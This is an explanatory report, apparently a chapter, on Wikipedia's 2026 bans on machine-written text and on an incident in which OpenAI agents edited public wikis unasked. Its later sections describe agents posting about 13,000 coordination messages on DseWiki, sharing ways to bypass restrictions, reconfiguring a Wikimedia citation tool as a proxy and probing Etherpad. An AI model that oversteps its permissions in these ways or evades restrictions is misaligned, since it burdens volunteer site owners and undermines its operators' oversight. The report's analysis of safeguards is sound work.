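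Two accounts in one month don't show how common such agents are, because editors know only about those they catch. TomWikiAssist wrote whole articles in a recognisable style, and HermeneuticMind kept editing through repeated warnings. To estimate how many quieter agents escape notice, researchers could show consenting patrollers a mix of small edits by people and agents, outside the live encyclopedia, and count how many of the agents' edits they miss.

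## English Wikipedia's 2026 rule on language models

On 20 March 2026, about two weeks after Ilyas Lebleu blocked TomWikiAssist, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule on language models that Lebleu had proposed. Unlike the bot policy, which covers how an account operates, the new rule covers the text. It bars most machine-written prose from articles, whether an agent saves it or a person pastes it in.

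### The ban and its exceptions

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits editors from using them to "generate or rewrite article content", because the resulting text often violates the core content policies. An editor breaks the rule by asking a chatbot for a paragraph on a town's history, even if every sentence is true, or by asking it to make an existing paragraph more neutral.

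One exception allows editors to use a model to copyedit their own writing, provided that a person reviews the model's suggestions before using any of them and the model adds no content of its own. Suppose an editor writes, "The factory close in 2009 after it's owner lost a large order." The editor may accept "closed" and "its" from a model. If the model also changes "after" to "because", the editor must reject that change because it adds a causal claim that the source may not support. The guideline includes a caution about such changes, which GPT-4 often made in the neutrality experiment.

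Editors soon tightened the wording. The version they first adopted allowed "refinements" to one's own writing, a word Adair still quoted on 23 March. By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduced the text, the rule allowed only "basic copyedits". The new wording makes it harder to justify having a model recast a dull paragraph, which an editor could have called a refinement. The amended text also lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, presumably for readers who don't know what a large language model is.

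The other exception covers translation from another language edition into English, which a separate guideline describes in detail. According to Quartz, translators must know the source language well enough to check the result. Boing Boing calls translation the only substantive exception, which seems right because a model can produce every sentence of a translated article.

The rule is a guideline, so editors should generally follow it, but it allows occasional exceptions. The community could therefore still agree to let a particular agent do something the text appears to rule out.

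### From speedy deletion to a near-total ban

In 2023, editors thought banning language models would be too harsh because the models helped some people work faster. By August 2025, opinion had shifted enough for them to adopt a speedy-deletion rule, which lets an administrator remove certain AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, during which a bad article can stay online for a week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that editors need to be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can produce them. One volunteer who reviewed new articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

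The speedy-deletion rule, G15, covers pages that a model generated and no person reviewed. The signs are sometimes obvious, such as an opening like "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or citations to sources that don't exist. Some people forget to delete the chatbot's closing offer to rewrite the text, according to Information Age. Lebleu called speedy deletion a "band-aid". G15 applies only to whole pages, and a page is much harder to identify once someone has removed these signs.

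In October 2025, editors discussed the first version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, and they promoted it on 24 November, according to Willison (2025). It prohibited only generating new articles "from scratch", so someone could paste five machine-written paragraphs into an existing article without breaking it. Adair reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

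A proposal to replace it with something more substantial failed, though editors agreed that they wanted better guidelines in the same spirit. Lebleu told the news site 404 Media that complaints to administrators were then increasingly about language models, and that editors were overwhelmed. Members of WikiProject AI Cleanup helped write the next draft. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* and Quartz both give the vote as 40 to 2, while some other reports give 44 to 2. Only about one in 6,000 of the site's monthly editors took part.

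### What people find when they check machine text

The best evidence that machine text violates the core content policies comes from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Wiki Education trains students and other newcomers to write for Wikipedia, and about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors come from its programmes. In 2025 it checked its participants' work.

The organisation ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, and none predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

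They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the articles, or about 12, had any. At least 119 articles, more than two thirds, cited real and relevant sources but failed verification. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. A program that only checks whether a source exists, like the one TomWikiAssist claimed to use, would have caught about 12 of these articles and missed more than 100 others that failed verification.

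The figures don't show how much worse machine text is than students' own writing, because Wiki Education reports no similar check of the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. Students make citation mistakes too, though probably not in nearly every sentence. The review covers chatbots from 2022 to mid-2025, and Wiki Education warns that its findings may not hold for later chatbots.

Most of the edits that Wiki Education's staff reverted had looked acceptable on a cursory reading. Cleaning up the articles took far longer than the students had probably spent creating them, and the organization concluded that its staff could have researched and written the text themselves in less time than it takes to verify a chatbot's version. Merely reading a machine-written draft before saving it is therefore not an adequate review. The staff proposed some of the worst articles for deletion, but other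 editors withdrew several of these proposals.

How well a person can check a model's text also depends on what they know about Wikipedia. *LLMs in Wikipedia* reports on interviews with 16 editors who had used language models in their edits. One had made about ten edits and another more than 159,000. They used the models to generate text and page code, search for sources, and correct or format their writing.

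The experienced editors knew how to adapt a model's output to the community's norms. They could use models to contribute in more ways, and other editors responded well. Much of this knowledge is tacit. If a model drafts a paragraph about a company, for example, an experienced editor knows to open each source, cut the praise, and ask whether one lawsuit deserves half the paragraph. The written policies cover these steps, but applying them takes practice.

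The newcomers relied on models to fill gaps in their knowledge and then had to judge the output without that knowledge. Other editors often rejected the results. The researchers call this a paradox because models make it easier to start contributing but require more skill. A newcomer who starts by adding a single reference can learn from a colleague's correction, while one who starts with a chatbot's complete article has to assess its sources, tone and balance on the first day.

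Only four of the 16 editors had edited for two years or less, and one of those had made more than 5,000 edits, so the evidence about newcomers is limited. It is consistent with what Wiki Education found among its students. It also points to a weakness in the guideline, since the copyediting exception, unlike the one for translation, doesn't require a relevant skill. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models advises editors to use models only if they can do so competently, but essays are non-binding advice from some editors.

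### What the rule leaves for an agent

Both exceptions assume that a person reviews the text before it enters an article. The table applies the guideline to jobs that an operator might give an agent. Several answers are interpretations, because the guideline doesn't mention agents.

| Job | Does the guideline allow it? |
|---|---|
| Write a new article or paragraph | No |
| Rewrite a biased sentence | No |
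| Correct spelling in the operator's own draft | Yes, if a person reviews each correction |
| Correct spelling in other people's articles | Probably not |
| Translate an article into English | Only if a person who knows the language checks it |
| Replace a dead link with an archived copy | Probably, because no prose changes |
| Tell an editor about a contradiction | Yes, if the editor writes the correction |

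If an operator lets the spelling-only agent from the earlier example work through 500 articles about towns, the exception doesn't cover its corrections, because it applies only to copyedits of the operator's own writing and other people wrote those articles. The guideline is better read as banning even a correction as small as changing "nto" to "not". An operator might argue that this doesn't rewrite anything, but if basic copyedits fell outside the ban, they wouldn't need an exception.

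Wikipedia's essay on large language models also describes the exception as covering one's own work, but editors do not appear to have ruled on an agent that only corrected other people's spelling. TomWikiAssist's case doesn't settle the question, because that agent wrote whole articles and Lebleu blocked it under the bot policy. Until editors decide, an operator would be wise to ask about such a task in the request for bot approval.

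It is also unclear how long a text remains an editor's "own writing". If other editors have reworked a paragraph, a model's suggested copyedits would apply to their sentences too. A cautious editor would run the copyedit before first saving the text, when nobody else has edited it.

Language models look more promising for tasks that add no prose to articles. In autumn 2025, Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous survey whenever they used an AI tool for their Wikipedia work. In 87% of 102 responses, students said the tool had helped. They used it to find gaps in articles, locate sources, and compare their drafts with a list of requirements. The survey was informal and measured students' opinions of the help, not the quality of the sources. Still, an agent could do much of this work by giving an editor a list of leads, as CLAIRE does with contradictions.

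English Wikipedia also prohibits generative AI in talk page discussions, according to Wiki Education, so an agent that posted its list of findings there in its own words could break the rule. A private list, or a fixed message written in advance by people, would be safer.

### The German and Spanish editions

German Wikipedia's rule directly addresses automatic editing. Its editors passed it by 208 votes to 108 in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* describes the terms, and Wikimedia Deutschland's *Herausforderung generative KI* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which says the community expects contributors to write their encyclopedic texts themselves.

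| | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the rule covers | Articles | Articles and discussion pages |
| Spelling and grammar help | For one's own writing, after review | Allowed |
| Translation | Allowed if the editor knows the language and checks the text | Allowed if the editor checks the text and its sources |
| AI tools that edit automatically | No specific provision | Banned unless a person reviews each change |
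| Evidence for penalties | More than writing style | Very clear evidence before a block |

The German rule is thus clearer about unattended agents. Even one that only corrected spelling would break it, because nobody would have reviewed each change. But the German exception for spelling and grammar, at least as The Decoder reports it, is not limited to one's own writing. German Wikipedia might therefore accept an agent that proposed spelling corrections to other people's articles if a person approved each one, while English Wikipedia's wording would probably exclude it.

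German Wikipedia also has a speedy-deletion rule that covers bad sources as well as signs of machine authorship. According to Wikimedia Deutschland, editors can have an article removed if its sources are implausible, clearly invented or wrongly attributed. They don't have to prove that a model wrote it, which is useful because sources are easier to check than authorship.

The German vote was larger and closer than the English one. Of the 316 people who voted, 65.8% were in favour, three votes short of the two-thirds majority that some opponents thought such a far-reaching decision should need. When The Decoder reported the result, English Wikipedia still relied on removing bad AI-written articles one at a time. It adopted its own ban less than five weeks after the German vote. Lebleu, who said that German Wikipedia and Stack Overflow had paved the way, expected other communities to follow.

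The available research on Spanish Wikipedia concerns bots. *Ediciones automáticas en Wikipedia en español* (Obregón and Candela, 2026) examined requests for bot approval, bot account types and bot edits from 2005 to 2026. Bots there have mostly maintained and improved existing content, and the community has limited and carefully regulated the automatic creation of articles. Even without a specific ban on language models, a request for an agent that wrote new articles would go against that tradition, while one that repaired references would fit it much better.

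Smaller editions face a different trade-off, because they lack both articles and people to check them. Korean Wikipedia's community welcomed its AI translation tool, WikiVault. One contributor to the edition in Kannada, a language of southern India, recommended writing articles with AI as long as people checked the facts. But faulty AI-assisted translations flooded the Greenlandic edition. Its administrator, who was not a native speaker, asked the wider community to consider the edition's future, and it has since closed, Wikimedia Deutschland reports. A ban prevents more possible articles in a small edition than in English Wikipedia, but bad articles are also a greater threat to a small edition because it has few fluent reviewers.

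### Finding text that breaks the rule

Volunteers do much of the enforcement on English Wikipedia. The Decoder reports that WikiProject AI Cleanup has more than 200 registered members, while Wikimedia Deutschland says over 100, and not all of them are active. The volunteers look for signs of language-model text, such as promotional words ("breathtaking"), curly quotation marks and citations unrelated to the subject. People can also produce all of these, and small edits rarely show any.

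Since 5 December 2025, an edit filter on English Wikipedia has automatically searched for possible AI-generated text. On 16 September 2026, editors added another for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Filters apply fixed conditions, so text that matches none of them passes. For example, a citation filter could recognise a tag that a chatbot had added to a web address, but anyone can delete the tag. Such a filter can also flag legitimate work. An editor who found a good newspaper article through a chatbot, read it and summarised it by hand has followed the guideline, but the link may still contain the tag. The filter could also miss a real source that doesn't support the sentence, which was the most common serious fault in Wiki Education's review.

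A newer tool, LLM Paste Check, displays a warning when someone pastes text that contains hidden data from one of the major chatbots. It works in the visual editor, which shows a page roughly as readers see it, but not in the window for editing page code. English Wikipedia switched it on for everyone on 24 September 2026, and the other language editions followed on 8 October. The tool can't recognise chatbot text if someone has retyped it or removed the hidden data. An agent that saves edits through Wikipedia's programming interface doesn't paste anything, so it would never trigger the warning.

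The warning should be most useful for newcomers who don't know the rule. Wiki Education's experience suggests that many of them will stop once told. In the second half of 2025, it checked its participants' edits with Pangram almost as soon as they were made and sent an automatic email when the program detected machine text. Most of the 1,406 alerts came from early exercises on participants' practice pages, and only 314 concerned live articles. Of the 6,357 new editors Wiki Education supported that autumn, 5% triggered an alert on a live article. It had expected about 25% based on the earlier trend.

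That comparison probably overstates what a warning can do by itself. The 25% is an extrapolation, and the programme combined its emails with training, videos and staff who reverted the text. Most participants also answered to an instructor or a course, unlike an anonymous visitor to Wikipedia.

### Accusing people who wrote their own text

Some people naturally write like a language model, so the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions. It recommends considering the editor's recent edits and whether the text complies with the core content policies.

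Even an accurate detector can accuse many people unfairly when few break the rule, just as a larger share of ClueBot NG's reverts are wrong when vandalism is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 editors had used a chatbot, a detector that catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would flag 9 editors correctly and about 10 wrongly.

Pangram may do better than this on ordinary prose. Researchers from Princeton University, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education ran it on student edits from 2015 until ChatGPT's release, and it correctly classified all of them as human. But the test didn't include writing by people who have since picked up phrases from chatbots. Pangram also wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines, until Wiki Education turned off the email alerts for those exercises and began sending it only the prose from each edit.

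Wiki Education avoided many arguments about authorship by having instructors check the text instead. When students insisted that they had written text Pangram flagged, Wiki Education allowed it back into the article if their instructor could confirm that it was accurate and find each fact in the cited source. Many instructors tried this and found that they could not verify the text. This approach is fairer to people whose own writing reads like a machine's, because they can clear themselves with their sources. But it is slow, and it works best when the person who added the text does the checking. Volunteers verifying an agent's edits get no such help from the agent.

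### Objections to the rule

A participant in the German vote called the ban well-intentioned but "not enforceable" without methods for detecting violations. The heise online article *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* also reports that critics doubted compliance could be checked. The critics are largely right about short edits and about operators who hide what they are doing. HermeneuticMind, the suspected agent that editors blocked in March, ignored repeated warnings, so a guideline would hardly have stopped it.

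A rule can help even when it misses many violations. Before March, an editor who wanted to remove a machine-written paragraph from an existing article generally had to find something wrong with it, which could mean opening every source. Now the editor can remove it if there is good enough evidence that a model wrote it. This moves some of the work back to the person who added the text. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal understanding that editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Pasting in a chatbot's answer breaks that understanding.

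David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but didn't think it was strict enough. Its exceptions do let anyone accused of pasting machine text claim to have asked only for a copyedit. Many of Wiki Education's participants made a similar claim, saying they had "just" used Grammarly, a writing assistant. Reviewers can sometimes test this claim because, in Wiki Education's experience, Grammarly's smallest corrections never triggered Pangram, while text from its more advanced features did. Abolishing the copyediting exception would add little protection and mainly affect honest editors, because nobody can tell from an article whether an editor used a model or a dictionary to correct a misspelling.

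Others regard a ban as too strict. Some German voters thought it would leave Wikipedia "stuck in the past" while schools and universities increasingly used AI. The English guideline partly addresses this complaint, because it doesn't restrict research with a chatbot and, as 404 Media notes, doesn't ban the automated tools Wikipedia already uses. ClueBot NG, for example, can still revert vandalism. Barkeep49, an influential editor who praised the rule, thought it still reflected the fact that language models have uses.

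The guideline rules out some help with small tasks. Suppose an agent finds 1,000 misspellings in other people's articles. An editor who could approve each correction with one click, in five seconds, would finish in about 1.4 hours. Typing the corrections by hand, at 20 seconds each, would take about 5.6 hours. The operator could avoid most of this loss by using an ordinary spelling program with a word list, which the guideline doesn't cover, and having a person approve its corrections. No such substitute exists for tasks like simplifying a dense paragraph in a neglected article, so the guideline does rule out help that some articles could use. But reviewers also have the most trouble noticing a changed meaning in this kind of edit.

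## OpenAI agents that edited public wikis without permission

English Wikipedia's rule on language models and its approval process for bots are both meant for people who want to add to an encyclopedia. But in spring and summer 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, edited public wikis although nobody appears to have asked them to. Most of the known edits were on DseWiki, a small German site for programmers. The Wikimedia Foundation later found signs of OpenAI's agents on its own sites, where they seem to have edited much less but sent a lot of traffic.

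### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

The Wikimedia Foundation announced on 5 October that it had identified edits it believes came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, the practice areas of a wiki, and none were on pages that general readers see. The findings appear in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), a statement by Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer.

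A few edits changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation considers these edits potentially malicious and thinks the agents meant to turn the tool into a proxy that would fetch data from other websites for them.

Nobody had asked for approval to run a bot. English Wikipedia's bot policy lets an unapproved bot make a few test edits in a sandbox, so such edits would be minor if an operator were there to explain them. Testing would not justify changing a tool that other editors rely on.

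Agents also tried and failed to compromise the Foundation's public copy of Etherpad, a shared note-taking program. Other agents, also probably OpenAI's, used it to write notes about their tasks, but this didn't appear to lead to coordination. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It was still worried about what could have happened, and about how much work it took to investigate the activity and trace it to a company.

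Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, links to the Foundation's published list of the edits so volunteers can inspect them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

### The partial outage in May

The Foundation also believes that OpenAI's agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. Wikidata is a shared database of facts, and the Query Service lets anyone search it with questions like "Which German towns have more than 50,000 inhabitants?" The Foundation says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May.

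Engineers described the outage at the time in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). On 7 May, scrapers (programs that collect data in bulk) began to overload the service with read-only requests, and many users' queries timed out. The service's protection against overload then slowed the program that copies new Wikidata edits into the search database. As the copy fell further behind, another safeguard began to limit requests to Wikidata itself, which disrupted the main site too.

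The engineers limited the heaviest users on 8 May, but the outage lasted through the weekend. They had based the limits on a sample of 1 in 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. On 11 May they searched the Query Service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed, possibly because such a sample counts a difficult query the same as a simple page view. After they limited that scraper too, the rate of timeouts returned to normal.

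The engineers blamed "a pool of scrapers" and named no company, so OpenAI's agents may have caused much, little or none of the load. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* notes that OpenAI has not independently verified any link. Some coverage was less cautious than the Foundation. For example, Sabah's *Wikipedia’yı çökerten gizem çözüldü* (2026), a Turkish report, presents the agents as the established cause.

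A limit on edits would not have prevented the outage, whoever was responsible. The dead-link agent described earlier could keep to its 50 edits a day and still send a million queries while looking for links to repair. Operators should therefore limit an agent's requests as well as its edits.

### Thousands of messages on DseWiki

In 2026, agents used DseWiki, short for Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki, to exchange messages. The site is unrelated to German Wikipedia and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

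Willison gives a timeline based on the researchers' report. On 11 May, agents posted test edits in the sandbox of another site, UseModWiki. They began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator removed this "spam" on 2 June. The agents returned on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They discovered the activity in late August, according to TechSpot, and published their report on 4 September.

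Counts of the edits vary. Reuters reported more than 15,000, while the researchers found roughly 17,000 on DseWiki and about 18,000 across all the sites they examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

The German news agency dpa-AFX summarises the researchers' analysis in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. The researchers concluded that the agents had been assigned to look up information on the web in several rounds. From the second round on, the agents had far less time to find an answer. Some also received questions that others had already answered, so they could save time by sharing information. They used the wiki to tell each other which questions might come next.

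This explanation comes from outside OpenAI. According to dpa-AFX, the company confirmed that the agents were its own but did not comment on these details. It did acknowledge that the agents had used wikis as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

Before OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, the evidence was strong but circumstantial. Some accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have chosen. The researchers traced 98.5% of the suspected edits to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but Azure has many other customers. More specific evidence came from related traffic through a ChatGPT service that fetches web pages, and from visits by internet addresses associated with OpenAI.

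### Guardrails for an agent that nobody expects to edit

Task limits, in-prompt policies and staged deployment usually work only if the operator knows that the agent will edit. TomWikiAssist's operator knew this and could have asked for approval. If the researchers are right about the assignment on DseWiki, OpenAI did not plan to edit the site, so it had nothing to request approval for and little reason to include a wiki's editing policies in the agents' prompts.

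The agents only had to find answers, but their assignment didn't limit the actions they could take to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that they had permission to use the web. On an open wiki, anyone who can read a page can usually edit it too.

Bri Frost of the training company Cloud Range told Muncaster that things tend to go wrong when inexperienced users give agents open-ended tasks. That doesn't fit this case well, because the operator was a leading AI developer and the task had a definite end. Her advice to test agents before giving them any tools is more relevant. She recommends checking whether they stay within their permissions and whether they try to work around restrictions.

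A software check that lets the agent open pages but blocks it from submitting changes would be safer than a prompt instruction such as "Do not edit any website". Edits can be difficult to distinguish from ordinary searches, however, because searches also submit text. The check would also have to withstand agents that look for gaps in it, since eSecurity Planet reports that the agents on DseWiki shared ways to bypass restrictions.

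An operator who checks only an agent's answers during a trial can miss unauthorized edits. Suppose the agent answers 95 of 100 research questions correctly but posts 30 messages on a stranger's wiki while working on them. It will pass the trial unless somebody also reads the log of its actions.

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out even with complete logs. After 3,000 runs without an unauthorised edit, the true rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, a million runs would include about 1,000 with such edits.

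The runs can also influence one another, because an agent that finds messages from other agents may start posting too. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this, so a trial should include many agents working at once, ideally on a closed copy of a few websites.

### A wiki with almost nobody watching

Community review worked at first on DseWiki, where the moderator found the messages nine days after they began and deleted them. But during the busiest week, the agents posted on average once every 47 seconds, or about 13,000 times. At 15 seconds per deletion, removing that many messages would take about 54 hours. According to dpa-AFX, the researchers found that the administrator could not keep up.

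English Wikipedia would have had far more people to handle the same number of edits. About 1,900 edits a day is less than 1% of what it received daily in January 2024, and its patrollers and filters check for spam around the clock. That pace was also well under the usual speed limit for its bots, so a limit designed for a busy wiki would not have protected DseWiki.

The owner of a quiet wiki could set a much lower limit. A limit of 20 edits a day for the whole site would have reduced the 13,000 edits to 140 and would rarely have affected the wiki's few human editors. The owner could also require approval before publication or turn off editing altogether. But a dormant wiki may have nobody willing to install and maintain these protections.

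Protecting one wiki may also send the agents to another. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the agents had tried "a variety of venues". Within a week of the researchers' report, Fortune wrote that they had reached 12 more websites, and volunteers were still finding others, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). This is a good reason to put the main safeguards where the agents run, since a developer can restrict all its agents at once.

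### How the activity came to light

On both sites, people noticed a disturbance months before the public learned of OpenAI's possible role.

| | DseWiki | Wikimedia's sites |
|---|---|---|
| First known sign | A moderator found spam on 2 June | Engineers found heavy traffic in early May |
| Who linked it to OpenAI | Four outside researchers | The Foundation's own staff |
| When the findings became public | 4 September | 5 October |
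| OpenAI's response | Confirmed that the agents were its own | Working with the Foundation to analyse the activity |

The engineers' record of the outage does not mention the edits, which the Foundation identified later. Muncaster reports that the Foundation began investigating after staff had read about agents on other sites. Without reports like the DseWiki researchers', a few odd sandbox edits might have stayed unexplained. DseWiki had no security team to investigate, and its case became public because outsiders reconstructed pages that the moderator had deleted.

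OpenAI could much more easily connect the edits with an assignment because it ran the agents. According to Fortune (2026), it confirmed the DseWiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not fully answer the complaint, which in Fortune's summary was about executives.

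Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, the company knew about the edits more than two months before the public did. But the test may have just ended, and the burst of edits in July makes a deliberate, complete shutdown somewhat less likely.

Early disclosure would have helped. In June, OpenAI could have told DseWiki's administrator which accounts and pages were involved and when the agents would stop. Other wikis could have searched their own histories for similar edits while the server logs were still recent. Deckelmann mentions no warning from OpenAI in her account of the Foundation's investigation.

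### Disclosure, identification and access since September

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the incident and promised to publish a framework "in the coming weeks" for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. According to dpa-AFX, the new rules would cover incidents less serious than a conventional cyberattack. This matters to wikis because thousands of unwanted edits to a public page may not involve breaking into anything. A wiki would benefit most if the rules required the company to notify the site itself within a fixed time.

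Sabah reported in October that OpenAI had delayed its newest model after observing a growing ability to deceive, and was spending more than half a million dollars a day to review logs. These measures respond to a series of incidents that includes the wiki edits and intrusions into Australian government systems. Reviewing logs could catch unauthorised edits that a check of the agents' answers would miss, but the cost suggests that it takes a lot of work.

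The Foundation mainly asks AI companies to make their agents easy for non-profit sites to identify, so that each site can choose how to deal with them. A name alone is not enough to identify an agent. Giuseppe Lavagetto, an engineer at the Foundation, found that most traffic using names such as "ChatGPTBot" or "ClaudeBot" did not come from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Signpost (2025). A site that blocked OpenAI by name would mostly block impostors and would still let through agents without a label.

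A company could instead publish the internet addresses its agents use, or add to each request a digital signature that a site's software could verify. As with WikiVault's tag, a program outside the model should add the signature. Either method would identify agents from companies that cooperate, but not those of an operator who wants to hide.

Engineers can limit access without knowing who is responsible. In May, they stopped the remaining scraper by recognising its pattern of requests. They then planned to exempt the program that updates the Query Service from the overload protection, and to improve their live analysis of traffic. The Foundation also offers a dataset for training AI and has agreements with several companies for more efficient access to its data. OpenAI is not among them, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*. Such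 an agreement could reduce crawling, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using a wiki as a message board.

Who should pay for the damage is still disputed. Deckelmann argues that AI companies profit from agents while volunteers and small organisations clean up after them. Greig reports that at a US Senate hearing shortly before her statement, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico on the day of Deckelmann's statement that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. That argument is weaker for a site like DseWiki, which gained nothing from the test its moderator had to clean up after.
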